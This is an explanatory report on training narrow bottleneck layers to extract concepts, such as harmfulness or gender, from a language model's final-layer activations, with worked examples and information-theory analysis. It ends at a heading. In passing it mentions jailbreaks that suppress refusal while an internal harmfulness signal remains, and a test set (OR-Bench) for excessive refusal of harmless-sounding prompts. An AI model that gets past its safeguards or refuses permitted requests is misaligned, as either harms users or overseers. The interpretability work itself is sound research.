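# Narrow Bottleneck Layers for Extracting Concepts from a Language Model's Final Layer

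## What is a bottleneck layer on a language model, and what is it for?

A bottleneck layer is a neural network layer whose output has far fewer entries than its input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, attach such layers to language models to find out what a model's behaviour depends on. The layer compresses the long list of numbers that the model has computed for a prompt into a handful. A simple predictor then uses that handful to predict how the model will respond, for example whether it will refuse the request. If two numbers are enough for the prediction, they may well correspond to the considerations behind the response, such as how harmful the request is. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train such a layer without listing those considerations in advance.

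### Activations and the final layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Each of its layers produces one vector per token position, called the layer's *activation*. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives sizes typical of a small model, with about 768 entries per activation and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Larger models have activations with several thousand entries. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the activation at the *final layer* is its last state. In this report, g(x) denotes the final-layer activation on a prompt x, and D is the number of entries in it.

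Only one short step separates g(x) from the model's output. The model stores D weights for each token w in its vocabulary, a vector u_w, and the score of the token is a weighted sum of the entries of g(x):

score(w) = u_w · g(x)

A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that they add up to one, which makes them probabilities. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the link in this form. The version in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) includes a normalisation of the activation just before the multiplication; if g(x) stands for the activation after that step, the relation is exactly linear. So is the comparison of two possible answers:

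log [ p(yes | x) / p(no | x) ] = (u_yes − u_no) · g(x)

Anything in the prompt that affects the next token must therefore affect g(x) in a way that a weighted sum can detect. Goyal and colleagues use this fact to justify putting a linear predictor on top of their bottleneck. But their step from tokens to concepts requires an extra assumption, because the score of "yes" is linear in the entries of g(x) but isn't guaranteed to be linear in a concept such as a person's occupation.

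### Why single entries rarely stand for one concept

In practice, activations *entangle* concepts, meaning that a single entry of g(x) responds to several concepts and each concept is spread over many entries. We therefore can't read a person's occupation from one entry and their gender from another.

Part of the explanation is that the axes of the residual stream have no special status. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, no operation on the residual stream singles out its individual entries, so a model is free to store a concept along any direction. Take a toy activation with two entries, a₁ and a₂, that stores occupation o and gender s along perpendicular diagonals:

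a₁ = (o + s)/√2 and a₂ = (o − s)/√2

Both entries now change with both concepts. The activation still holds all the information, since (a₁ + a₂)/√2 equals o and (a₁ − a₂)/√2 equals s. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that such a rotation is enough to make entries look mixed even when the underlying directions do not overlap.

Overlap is the more troublesome possibility. A space with D dimensions has room for only D mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents many more concepts than that. Some directions must then overlap, which is called superposition, and a reading along one also picks up the others. Shi and colleagues give the smallest case, in which two concepts are stored in a single number. If each concept is rarely present, a suitable non-linear decoder can recover both almost perfectly, while the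 best linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, but the rotation problem exists whether or not superposition occurs.

Individual entries do have a special status in a transformer's MLP blocks, which are sublayers that apply a non-linear function to each entry separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. The final-layer activation, however, belongs to the residual stream, so extracting concepts from it requires a map that undoes the mixing.

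### The income example

Goyal and colleagues explain their method with an example. A prompt gives a person's short biography and asks the model whether that person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose the probability of "yes" is high for lawyers and doctors and low for painters and teachers, regardless of gender. For accountants and lecturers, whose pay lies in between, suppose the probability is higher if the biography describes a man than if it describes a woman. A model could learn such a pattern from correlations in its training text.

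| Occupation level | Bio of a man | Bio of a woman |
|---|---|---|
| High (lawyer, doctor) | high-paid | high-paid |
| Medium (accountant, lecturer) | medium-paid man | medium-paid woman |
| Low (painter, teacher) | low-paid | low-paid |

The six combinations of occupation level and gender produce four *behaviour classes*, each with its own range of p(yes | x). A behaviour class is one of K groups of model responses, and here K is 4. An expert can set the boundaries between classes by hand, or an algorithm can cluster the model's next-token probabilities. For refusals, Goyal and colleagues estimated how likely the model was to open with a phrase such as "I am sorry" or "I cannot", then clustered prompts into classes of high, medium and low refusal probability.

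Occupation level and gender are the *concepts*. Barez and colleagues use that word broadly, for any distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts. Goyal and colleagues need a narrower definition, in which a concept is a variable whose value affects the behaviour in question. They also require the concepts to be complete, meaning that someone who knows their values learns nothing more about the behaviour class from the prompt. In the income example, the person's university, hobbies and bio length are *nuisance* information because they make no further difference to the answer. The division depends on the behaviour. If the prompt asked where the person had studied, the university would be the concept and the salary bracket would be nuisance information.

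Gender matters in only one row of the table, so an auditor who tested the model only on doctors and painters would find no gender effect and might reasonably stop looking. A method for discovering concepts should find this kind of dependence.

The example is hypothetical. When Goyal and colleagues tested their method on real biographies, they used a rule to assign the four classes from each person's occupation and gender, so they would know the right answer.

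### The parts of the layer

The bottleneck has two parts. The first is the *encoder*, written τ, a small neural network that takes in the activation g(x) and puts out a much shorter vector:

ẑ = τ(g(x)), with d entries, where d is smaller than D

The *width* of the bottleneck is d. In the income example d is 2, so on a small model the encoder would compress 768 numbers into two. The second part is the *readout*, a single linear layer that computes a score for each of the K behaviour classes from ẑ alone and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts both parts to make the predicted class match the label, and a further loss term pushes each entry of ẑ towards a single concept.

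Ideally, one entry of ẑ tracks gender and the other tracks occupation level. Their order, scale and sign are arbitrary. The entries also have no labels, so a person has to look at the bios with the highest and lowest values of each entry and decide what they have in common. Goyal and colleagues did this for refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, and interpreted the two entries as harmfulness and topic.

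The encoder, bottleneck and readout form a side branch of the model. The model computes next-token probabilities from g(x) and the token weights, without using ẑ, so removing the bottleneck leaves its answers unchanged. Changing the gender coordinate of an accountant's ẑ from woman to man changes the class the readout predicts, but not the model's answer. Accurate readout predictions therefore leave open whether the model itself relies on the quantities the encoder extracts.

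### Which labels the method needs

Older methods of finding gender in an activation start from labels. To train a linear probe, a researcher collects bios labelled by gender, records the model's activation on each, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the activation. A concept activation vector comes from much the same procedure. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes feeding a network examples with and without the concept, fitting a linear classifier to the activations, and taking the vector perpendicular to its decision boundary as the concept's direction. Both techniques work well for a concept the researcher already has in mind, but an auditor who didn't suspect gender would not have collected the labels. Goyal and colleagues add that relying on labels favours concepts that are easy to annotate, such as tense or pronoun use.

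Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), that unlabelled data alone cannot determine the underlying factors. For any set of independent factors, there are infinitely many other sets that thoroughly mix the originals and account for the data equally well. For example, if two independent factors each follow the standard bell curve, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new quantities that are also independent and follow the same curve, but each mixes both originals. The two descriptions imply exactly the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

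The theorem covers arbitrary data, with no assumptions about how it arose. Real data may have structure that favours one solution, and a method can add an assumption, as sparse autoencoders do when they assume that only a few of a great many features are active at once. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that choosing between solutions in practice requires either supervision or an assumption.

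Goyal and colleagues rely on both labels and an assumption. Their method needs a behaviour label for every prompt but no concept labels. In the income example, it receives each biography with one of the four classes, but no label for gender or occupation. Behaviour labels are easy to get because they come from the model's own outputs. The researchers also assume that, for every concept, some pair of classes differs only in that concept, as medium-paid men and medium-paid women differ only in gender.

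The paper's abstract calls the method "unsupervised", which is debatable. The introduction describes it more exactly as working without ground-truth concept labels, and the conclusion places it among "weakly supervised" tools. Part of the theory comes from *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022), which, as its title indicates, addresses a supervised setting. The method is best described as unsupervised about concepts and supervised about behaviour, although the published experiments depart slightly from this because they relied on concept labels to choose the number and size of the encoder's layers. For the biography tests, Goyal and colleagues made that choice using a score that compares ẑ with the true gender and occupation labels, and they then used the best settings in the refusal study.

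### Where the idea comes from

Narrow concept layers were first used in modern deep learning for image recognition. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of an ordinary image classifier to have one entry for each concept on a list, and trained each entry to match its concept. One network graded arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and another identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The models lost little or no accuracy. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the best one misidentified 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for a standard network.

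In these models the final prediction depends on the image only through the concepts. A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that entry, and the predicted grade changes accordingly. But somebody has to write the list of concepts and label the training images with them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists the cost of those labels among the approach's main drawbacks, although later variants don't need them.

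The layer of Goyal and colleagues is also narrow, but it sits beside a finished language model and has no list of concepts to match. Its mathematics comes from causal representation learning, a field that studies when data and assumptions together determine hidden variables. Because no concept labels fix what each entry represents, the method relies much more on the layer being narrow. Goyal and colleagues write that the bottleneck "serves to filter out irrelevant factors, retaining only information necessary for predicting" the behaviour class.

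That sentence makes two claims. The first is that the layer keeps what matters, so the two numbers in ẑ still encode a person's occupation level, and their gender where the answer depends on it. The second is that it discards the rest, so nobody could work out from those two numbers where the person studied or how long the bio was. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. A coordinate that tracked occupation level but also varied slightly with the length of the bio could still sort nearly every prompt into the right class, but an auditor who took it for a pure measure of occupation level would sometimes mistake a difference in length for a difference in occupation level.

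## How is the layer built and trained?

Whether the two numbers in ẑ keep what matters and discard the rest depends on what the training procedure rewards. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect prompts that bear on the behaviour, such as biographies followed by the salary question.
2. Run the language model on each prompt and record its response, or the probability of each possible response.
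3. Sort the responses into K behaviour classes, so that every prompt has a label c.
4. Take the final-layer activation g(x) for each prompt.
5. Compute ẑ = τ(g(x)) with the encoder.
6. Compute a probability for each class from ẑ with the linear readout.
7. Adjust the weights of the encoder and the readout so that the labelled class becomes more probable.

Labelling happens once, while encoding, prediction and adjustment repeat over many small batches of prompts. An earlier abstract that Drouin co-wrote, *Towards Disentangled High-level Causal Explanations in Text*, outlines the same design and a first test on income prediction.

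### From responses to labels

In their refusal study, Goyal and colleagues took the labels from a real model's output. They gathered 1,500 prompts: 500 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones and 500 that merely sound harmful.

They give no formula for estimating the probability of refusal from the model's opening words. The natural one multiplies the token probabilities within each refusal phrase, then adds the results. Suppose the model begins with "I" with probability 0.8, then continues with "cannot" with probability 0.5 or "am sorry" with probability 0.3. The estimated probability of refusal is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64.

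Clustering prompts by a single probability means choosing cut points. If six prompts have refusal probabilities of 0.03, 0.06, 0.48, 0.55, 0.94 and 0.97, almost any algorithm will cut in the two wide gaps. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cuts are fairly arbitrary, and prompts at 0.69 and 0.71 may get different labels while prompts at 0.71 and 0.99 get the same one. Goyal and colleagues do not report their clustering algorithm or the cut points it produced. The labels also lose their order, because the training loss treats high, medium and low as unrelated categories.

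For the biographies, the researchers assigned the classes with a rule and used the language model only to supply g(x). They took 20,000 bios from BiasBios, a public dataset that records each person's occupation and gender. They ranked the occupations by median male salary in US Department of Labor statistics and split the ranking into thirds, which gave the three occupation levels used in the rule. Because the labels don't come from the model's responses, these tests can show whether the encoder finds gender and occupation level in an activation, but not whether the model's own salary judgements depend on them.

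### One prompt through the network

Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries. An encoder with one hidden layer of 256 entries reduces them to two numbers in two steps:

h = ReLU(W₁ g(x) + b₁), with 256 entries

ẑ = W₂ h + b₂, with 2 entries

Each entry of h starts as a weighted sum of all 4,096 activation entries plus a constant. The ReLU function then replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without that step, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. Each entry of ẑ is a weighted sum of the 256 hidden entries plus a constant.

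Suppose the prompt is the bio of a male accountant and the encoder produces ẑ = (0.2, 0.9). Suppose also that training has gone well enough for the first entry to track occupation level, with zero as medium, and for the second to track gender, with positive values for men. The readout stores a weight vector q_c for each class, multiplies it with ẑ to get a score, and applies softmax to the four scores. With some convenient weights, the result is:

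| Class | Weights q_c | Score q_c · ẑ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-paid | (2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.178 |
| Medium-paid man | (0, 2) | 1.8 | 0.722 |
| Medium-paid woman | (0, −2) | −1.8 | 0.020 |
| Low-paid | (−2, 0) | −0.4 | 0.080 |

The label is "medium-paid man", so the loss on this prompt is −log 0.722, or about 0.33. Had the label been "medium-paid woman", the loss would have been 3.93. A readout that gave every class a probability of one quarter would score 1.39 on any prompt. Averaged over N prompts, the prediction loss is

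L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | ẑᵢ)

which is the standard cross-entropy loss for classification. In the manuscript that Goyal and colleagues submitted for review, the formula lacks the minus sign. Taken literally, minimising it would push the probability of the correct class towards zero. The appendix calls the same formula a cross-entropy loss, so this is surely a slip.

The update depends on how the loss responds to small changes. For the accountant, the loss falls at a rate of about 0.20 as the first entry of ẑ decreases and about 0.60 as the second increases, so the update mainly favours a clearer signal of gender. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, converts these two rates into a small correction for every weight in the encoder, and corrects the readout's weights in the same pass.

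Goyal and colleagues add a second, contrastive loss, whose purpose is to line up each entry of ẑ with a single concept.

### The assumption behind the linear readout

The readout's form matches an assumption about the true concepts z, namely that the probability of each class is log-linear in them:

p(c | z) = exp(w_c · z) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · z)

Here w_c is a fixed vector of weights for class c, and the sum runs over all K classes. For any two classes k and l it follows that

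log [ p(k | z) / p(l | z) ] = (w_k − w_l) · z

So a given change in one concept multiplies the odds between two classes by the same factor, whatever the values of the other concepts. With the weights in the table, raising the gender entry by 0.5 multiplies the odds of "medium-paid man" over "medium-paid woman" by e², about 7.4, for both accountants and doctors. Even so, gender matters only in the middle row of the income example. A doctor has a 98% probability of "high-paid" at both ẑ = (3, 1) and ẑ = (3, −1), because both medium classes are so unlikely at that occupation level that the odds between them hardly matter.

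The formula cannot fit some other patterns, such as a model that gives cautious medical advice to the very young and the very old, and ordinary advice to everyone else. The log-odds of caution would have to fall with age and then rise again, but the formula allows only a steady rise or a steady fall. An encoder could work around this by computing distance from middle age instead of age. The readout would then predict well, but an auditor looking for age in ẑ would find that distance instead. The choice of readout therefore partly determines which quantities can appear as concepts.

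The formula as written also has no constant term for each class. If refusal depended on harmfulness alone, a different class would score highest at each end of the scale, and the middle class never would. A standard linear layer adds a constant to each score, which removes the problem.

The analogy that Goyal and colleagues draw with next-token scores is loose for refusals. The activation at the end of the prompt is linearly related to the score of the first token only, and "I cannot", "I am sorry" and "I can help with that" all begin with "I". The words that make the reply a refusal come from activations at later positions. The behaviour class is related even less directly to the end-of-prompt activation, since it comes from clustering probabilities that already combine several tokens.

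The theory of Goyal and colleagues also contains some tension, because it assumes log-linear probabilities but describes the behaviour class as the output of a function that returns exactly one class for each prompt. If the concepts determine the class, as they do under the rule for the biographies, every true probability is 0 or 1. The exponential formula can approach those values as the weights grow but cannot reach them with finite weights, so the log-linear assumption holds at best approximately on the biographies.

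### How large the encoder is

The encoder's first layer in the worked example has 4,096 × 256 weights and 256 constants, or 1,048,832 parameters. Its second layer has 514 parameters, and a readout with a constant for each class has 12. A linear encoder, which maps the 4,096 entries directly to two, has 8,194 parameters, about 1/128 as many as the two-layer encoder.

Almost all the parameters lie before the narrow point. The hidden size, 256 here, is the length of an intermediate vector inside the encoder and is separate from the width d. Widening the hidden layer to 512 would double the parameter count and let the encoder compute more complicated functions of the activation, but d would stay at 2, so the readout would still receive two numbers.

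For text, Goyal and colleagues tried encoders with 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers and hidden sizes of 64, 128, 256 or 512. If the layer count includes the one that outputs ẑ, the encoders have between about 262,000 and 5.8 million parameters on a 4,096-entry activation. They do not report which combination performed best, so readers cannot tell whether the two coordinates for refusal came from a shallow network or a sixteen-layer one. This matters for judging whether the language model itself uses those coordinates.

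The training sets are small. The refusal study, for example, had 1,050 prompts available for training, fewer than the 4,096 entries in an activation. Unless some of the prompts' activations are linearly dependent, even the linear encoder could map each training prompt to any chosen point in the plane, and so fit any labels. Only accuracy on prompts held out from training would therefore be evidence that the encoder had found a concept.

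### Reported settings

Goyal and colleagues split every dataset into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Besides biographies and refusals, they used artificial data made from known concepts, with a small neural network in place of the language model.

| | Artificial data | Biographies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,500 |
| Encoder layers | 2 | 2, 4, 8 or 16 | as chosen for biographies |
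| Hidden size | 4 | 64, 128, 256 or 512 | as chosen for biographies |
| Width d | 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Passes over the data (epochs) | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| Hardware | 4 CPUs | 4 GPUs (1 for DistilBERT) | 4 GPUs |
| Approximate time | 20 minutes | 17 hours (45 minutes for DistilBERT) | 2.25 hours |

The GPU times are for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B, except where the table lists DistilBERT, a much smaller model with 66 million parameters. Each GPU was a Tesla P100 with 12 gigabytes of memory.

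For text, the researchers kept the default optimiser and learning-rate schedule of Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, these are AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, and a schedule that lowers the learning rate linearly after any warm-up. The manuscript doesn't give the learning rate or batch size. *Training Arguments*, a reference page for Sentence Transformers, which is built on Transformers, lists defaults of 0.00005 for the learning rate, 8 prompts per device and 3 epochs. The manuscript also reports 3 epochs, so the researchers may have used the other two defaults as well. With 8 prompts per update, training the refusal encoder would take about 400 updates in total.

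### What the manuscript leaves open

Goyal and colleagues do not specify which token position g(x) comes from, and common practice is not evidence of what they did. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a concept module that processes every token's final-layer vector separately, but a method that assigns one class to a whole prompt has to select one vector or combine several. For Llama and Qwen, the last token of the prompt is the obvious candidate because the model predicts the start of its answer from there. It is also the usual choice in software. Hugging Face's Llama classifier reads the last token, according to the library's description quoted in the forum thread *When training Llama for sequence classification, should the final token be an EOS?* on the company's site. DistilBERT processes text in both directions, and course notes from Calvin University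 describe the start token as the common choice for such models.

For refusals, the token position the encoder reads could change which concepts it finds. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work in which Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction for harmfulness at the instruction token and a separate one for refusal at the token after the instruction. They also found that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, can suppress the refusal while the internal signal of harmfulness remains. If the same split exists at the final layer, an encoder that reads the instruction token may mostly pick up what the request is about, while one that reads the token after the instruction may mostly pick up the decision to refuse.

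The manuscript also does not specify whether the language model is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the bottleneck trains. The training objective lists only the encoder, the readout and the quantities in the contrastive loss as optimised, which implies that the model is frozen. The method's purpose requires this too, because training the language model together with the encoder would alter the model that the encoder is meant to describe.

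The hardware also suggests this. Hugging Face puts the memory for a 65-billion-parameter model at 130 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, or two bytes per parameter. At that rate, Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 gigabytes, which is too much for one of the P100s but fits easily on four. Training all its weights with AdamW would also require storing a gradient and two running averages for each weight, bringing the total to about 64 gigabytes even at 16 bits. The four GPUs have 48 gigabytes in total, so full training would have been possible only by moving some of this data to the computer's main memory.

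Because the language model is frozen, its activations for all 20,000 bios need to be computed only once, and they fit in about 164 megabytes. An encoder of this size should then train in minutes. The researchers report 17 hours without explaining the figure. They probably either reran the language model in every epoch or included the search over encoder sizes.

Finally, the manuscript presents the prediction loss and the contrastive loss as two components of one objective without stating how to combine them. The usual approach is a weighted sum:

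total loss = prediction loss + λ × contrastive loss

Goyal and colleagues give no value for λ and do not confirm that they used a sum. If λ is close to zero, the encoder learns to predict the class but has little pressure to separate the concepts. If λ is very large, the encoder may reduce the contrastive term but predict the class less accurately. According to the manuscript's checklist, the code is in the supplementary material, so anyone repeating the experiments should use it to find the weighting, the token position and how the language model's weights were treated.

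## Does the bottleneck filter out information irrelevant to the behaviour?

Neither the prediction loss nor the contrastive loss penalises the layer for keeping irrelevant information. If the layer does filter it out, as Goyal and colleagues write, the filtering must result from the layer's narrowness.

A bottleneck is *sufficient* if it keeps everything that helps to predict the class, and *minimal* if it keeps nothing else. High accuracy on held-out prompts is good evidence that it is sufficient, but testing whether it is minimal requires looking for information that the readout may never use.

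### Measuring what ẑ keeps

The *entropy* H(A) of a variable measures uncertainty about its value, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair ten-sided die has log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits. *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

where H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. If a model refuses half of a set of prompts, the class has 1 bit of entropy. A ẑ that always reveals the class has 1 bit of mutual information with it. If the best guess from ẑ is always 90% likely to be right, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It is zero only when the two variables are independent.

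Sufficiency then means that I(ẑ; c) = I(g(x); c). Minimality means that I(n; ẑ) = 0 for a nuisance n unrelated to the class. In a concept layer, minimality fails when a coordinate carries information beyond its concept, which is called *leakage*.

The encoder receives only the activation, so it cannot add information about the nuisance:

I(n; ẑ) ≤ I(n; g(x))

This is an instance of the *data processing inequality*, which *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) discusses for concept layers. If the activation contains no information about a bio's length, neither does ẑ. But the two sides of the inequality can be equal, so it doesn't guarantee that a further layer removes any information.

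In 2000, Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed an objective that rewards sufficiency and penalises excess information, called the *information bottleneck*. In the notation used here, an encoder trained this way minimises

−I(ẑ; c) + β · I(g(x); ẑ)

and a larger β makes each retained bit more expensive. The prediction loss of Goyal and colleagues stands in for the first term, because average cross-entropy can't fall below H(c | ẑ). They have no second term, which amounts to setting β to zero. Their layer is a bottleneck in the sense of having few entries, but its training does not limit how much information those entries hold.

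Minimality also depends on the target. Under the rule for the biographies, a doctor is "high-paid" regardless of gender, so a ẑ that was strictly minimal for the class would drop the gender of doctors. Goyal and colleagues want a ẑ that keeps the concepts, including gender, and drops the rest. The two goals can coincide if the class probabilities are log-linear in the concepts, because gender then still slightly affects a doctor's probabilities. With the readout weights from the worked example, a doctor at ẑ = (3, 1) has a 1.8% chance of "medium-paid man" and a 0.03% chance of "medium-paid woman". Changing the sign of the second entry swaps these two figures and leaves the rest of the prediction unchanged.

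### Why few numbers can hold a lot of information

Let c be 1 if a model refuses a prompt and 0 if it answers, and let n be a digit from 0 to 9 that records the prompt's length in ten bands. An encoder of width one could output

ẑ = 10c + n

A refused prompt in length band 7 gets ẑ = 17, and an answered prompt in the same band gets ẑ = 7. A readout that thresholds ẑ at 9.5 predicts every refusal correctly, but the last digit of ẑ still gives the length band. If refusal c and length band n are independent and all their values are equally likely, ẑ holds log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, only one of which concerns the behaviour.

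Cross-entropy barely penalizes an encoder for keeping the length. If the readout's log-odds of refusal are 20 × (ẑ − 9.5), the average loss is about 0.0000045, so dropping the length could lower the loss by at most that amount.

The bottleneck's width also does little to limit information in practice. Two 32-bit numbers can hold 64 bits, and fewer than 11 bits are enough to tell all 1,500 refusal prompts apart. Gradient descent is unlikely to find a neat decimal code that identifies each prompt, but it could easily leave a coordinate that mostly tracks refusal and varies slightly with length. An untrained encoder has random weights, so ẑ starts as an arbitrary mixture of the information in the activation. Training puts little pressure on the encoder to remove parts of that mixture that hardly affect the loss.

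### What noise changes

Random noise added to ẑ makes closely spaced values hard to tell apart. For bell-curve noise, Claude Shannon's formula gives the most information that one number can carry:

capacity = ½ · log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, the capacity is ½ · log₂ 16, or 2 bits. The packed code needs 4.32 bits, which requires a ratio of at least 399.

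At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, the noise added to the packed code has a standard deviation of about 1.5, since the values 0 to 19 have a variance of 33.25. Rounding to the nearest whole number then recovers the original value less than a third of the time. The threshold at 9.5 misclassifies about 5.8% of prompts, because values such as 9 and 10 are too close together. An encoder that ignored length could use the same variance to place all refusals at one point and all answers at another, which would reduce the error rate to about 0.005%. When noise is present, training on the prediction loss alone therefore favours dropping the length.

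Noise alone doesn't fully solve the problem. Unless something limits the size of the encoder's outputs, the encoder can multiply them all by ten and raise the signal-to-noise ratio a hundredfold. A capacity limit also restricts only how much information gets through, not which information. In the example, the class takes up one of the two available bits, so the other could carry some information about length.

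The *variational information bottleneck* deals with both problems by putting a price on information. For each prompt the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every coordinate, and the readout receives a random draw from that bell curve. The training loss includes a penalty per coordinate of

½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

multiplied by β. The penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ² is 1 for every prompt, in which case the coordinate is pure noise. Any dependence on the prompt costs something, so it survives only if it improves the prediction enough. *OTCR* (2025), which uses this penalty on token representations for extracting information from text and images, describes irrelevant dimensions collapsing to exactly those values. The average penalty is an upper bound on the information retained, so reducing it reduces a ceiling on I(g(x); ẑ).

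*Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck* (Li and Eisner, 2019) is an early application to a language model. Li and Eisner compressed the word vectors of ELMo, a language model that predates today's chatbots, and trained a parser to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the compressed vectors. Moderate compression made the parser more accurate in eight of nine languages, while only reducing the number of dimensions did not bring the same benefit. Li and Eisner explain that noise can remove information even from a wide representation, and can remove more for some words than for others. For example, a parser may need only the part of speech for an adjective, but the specific word for a preposition.

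Several recent systems apply the same principle. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses it to remove details unrelated to preference in a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses it to select the parts of a language model that matter for a task. *VIB-Probe* (2026) is the closest in design to the layer of Goyal and colleagues. It trains a variational bottleneck on the outputs of a vision-language model's attention heads to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that the image does not support. These methods could be combined with a narrow concept layer fairly easily, since the encoder would only need to output a variance alongside each entry of ẑ.

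### What accurate prediction can certify

Without restrictions on the encoder, no level of predictive success can establish minimality. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves this with a simple construction. Take any encoder and readout, append an extra entry e(x) to ẑ, and give that entry a weight of zero in the readout:

new ẑ = (τ(g(x)), e(x))

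new score for class k = q_k · τ(g(x)) + 0 · e(x)

The predictions and the loss stay the same, but ẑ now contains whatever e(x) stores. Sevetlidis illustrated this with classifiers trained on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four visual styles, by appending the style to their representations. A linear classifier's accuracy at reading the style from the representation rose from 66.7% to 100%, while every object prediction stayed the same. Appending the style guarantees the 100%, but the 66.7% shows that the original representation already held a good deal of information about style.

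A fixed width rules out simply appending entries, and a suitable readout goes further. In the worked example, an observer can compute both entries of ẑ from the predicted probabilities:

ẑ₁ = ¼ · ln [ p(high-paid) / p(low-paid) ]

ẑ₂ = ¼ · ln [ p(medium-paid man) / p(medium-paid woman) ]

A readout with this property is *injective*, meaning that different values of ẑ always give different predictions. So if the length of a bio affects ẑ, it must also affect the predicted probabilities. Similarly, Sevetlidis proves that with an injective readout, transforming the input leaves the representation unchanged exactly when it leaves the prediction unchanged.

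The best argument for the filtering claim starts from the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If the true probabilities depend only on the concepts, and the readout is injective, then a perfectly trained ẑ must also depend only on the concepts. Goyal and colleagues prove a similar result in their first theorem. Under their log-linear assumption, ẑ equals the true concepts up to an affine map, which may still mix them. So under these conditions, a narrow layer can filter without an explicit information penalty.

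Those conditions are hard to meet. Surplus dimensions can let the bottleneck keep irrelevant information, so the choice of width matters. Training must also come very close to the optimum, but the loss provides almost no training signal when the class is nearly certain. For a medium-paid man, the loss is 0.00009 when ẑ is (0, 5) and 0.00001 when it is (0, 6). Bio length could therefore move the gender coordinate by a whole unit while changing the loss by less than a ten-thousandth. This problem applies to the biographies because a fixed rule determines their classes. The theorem also does not account for an encoder that fits accidental patterns, which is a risk with the refusal study's small training set.

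### Nuisance information that helps the prediction

Unlike in the examples so far, the nuisance is often related to the class, and the prediction loss then rewards the encoder for keeping it. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, describe a network that identifies animals in photographs. If dogs usually appear on grass, the network may use the grass to predict "dog", although grass does not make an animal a dog. They call such a feature spurious. Features can also be redundant. If every dog in the data has four legs, counting the legs adds nothing once the network has recognised the dog's face.

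An information penalty discourages redundant features because they take up bits without improving the prediction. It gives no general protection against spurious features, which may improve the prediction enough to justify the bits they use.

Sevetlidis's experiments on Waterbirds, a set of bird images, show both the effect of narrowness and its limits. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the nuisance is whether the background shows water or land. Sevetlidis trained each type of model ten times and chose versions that performed similarly on the bird task. Effective rank measures how many directions a representation's variation is spread over.

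| Model | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| Narrow bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| Variational information bottleneck | 88.8% | 85.5% | 1.8 |

The background column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the background from the representation, where guessing would score 50%. Compressing the variation from about 36 directions to about two removed surprisingly little information about the background, and the variational version kept slightly more than the plain one. The narrow bottleneck's accuracy fell to 55.2% on its worst combination of bird and background, so the models probably relied on the background to classify the birds, and much of this "nuisance" information was useful for that task.

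The refusal study may have the same problem. Goyal and colleagues took harmful prompts from four collections written to test safety, and harmless ones from Alpaca, which contains everyday instructions. They took prompts that only sound harmful from OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusal. Prompts from different collections probably differ in length and phrasing as well as in harmfulness, so an encoder could partly learn to recognise which collection a prompt came from. Testing it on held-out prompts from the same collections would not reveal this.

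### Experiments that penalise leakage directly

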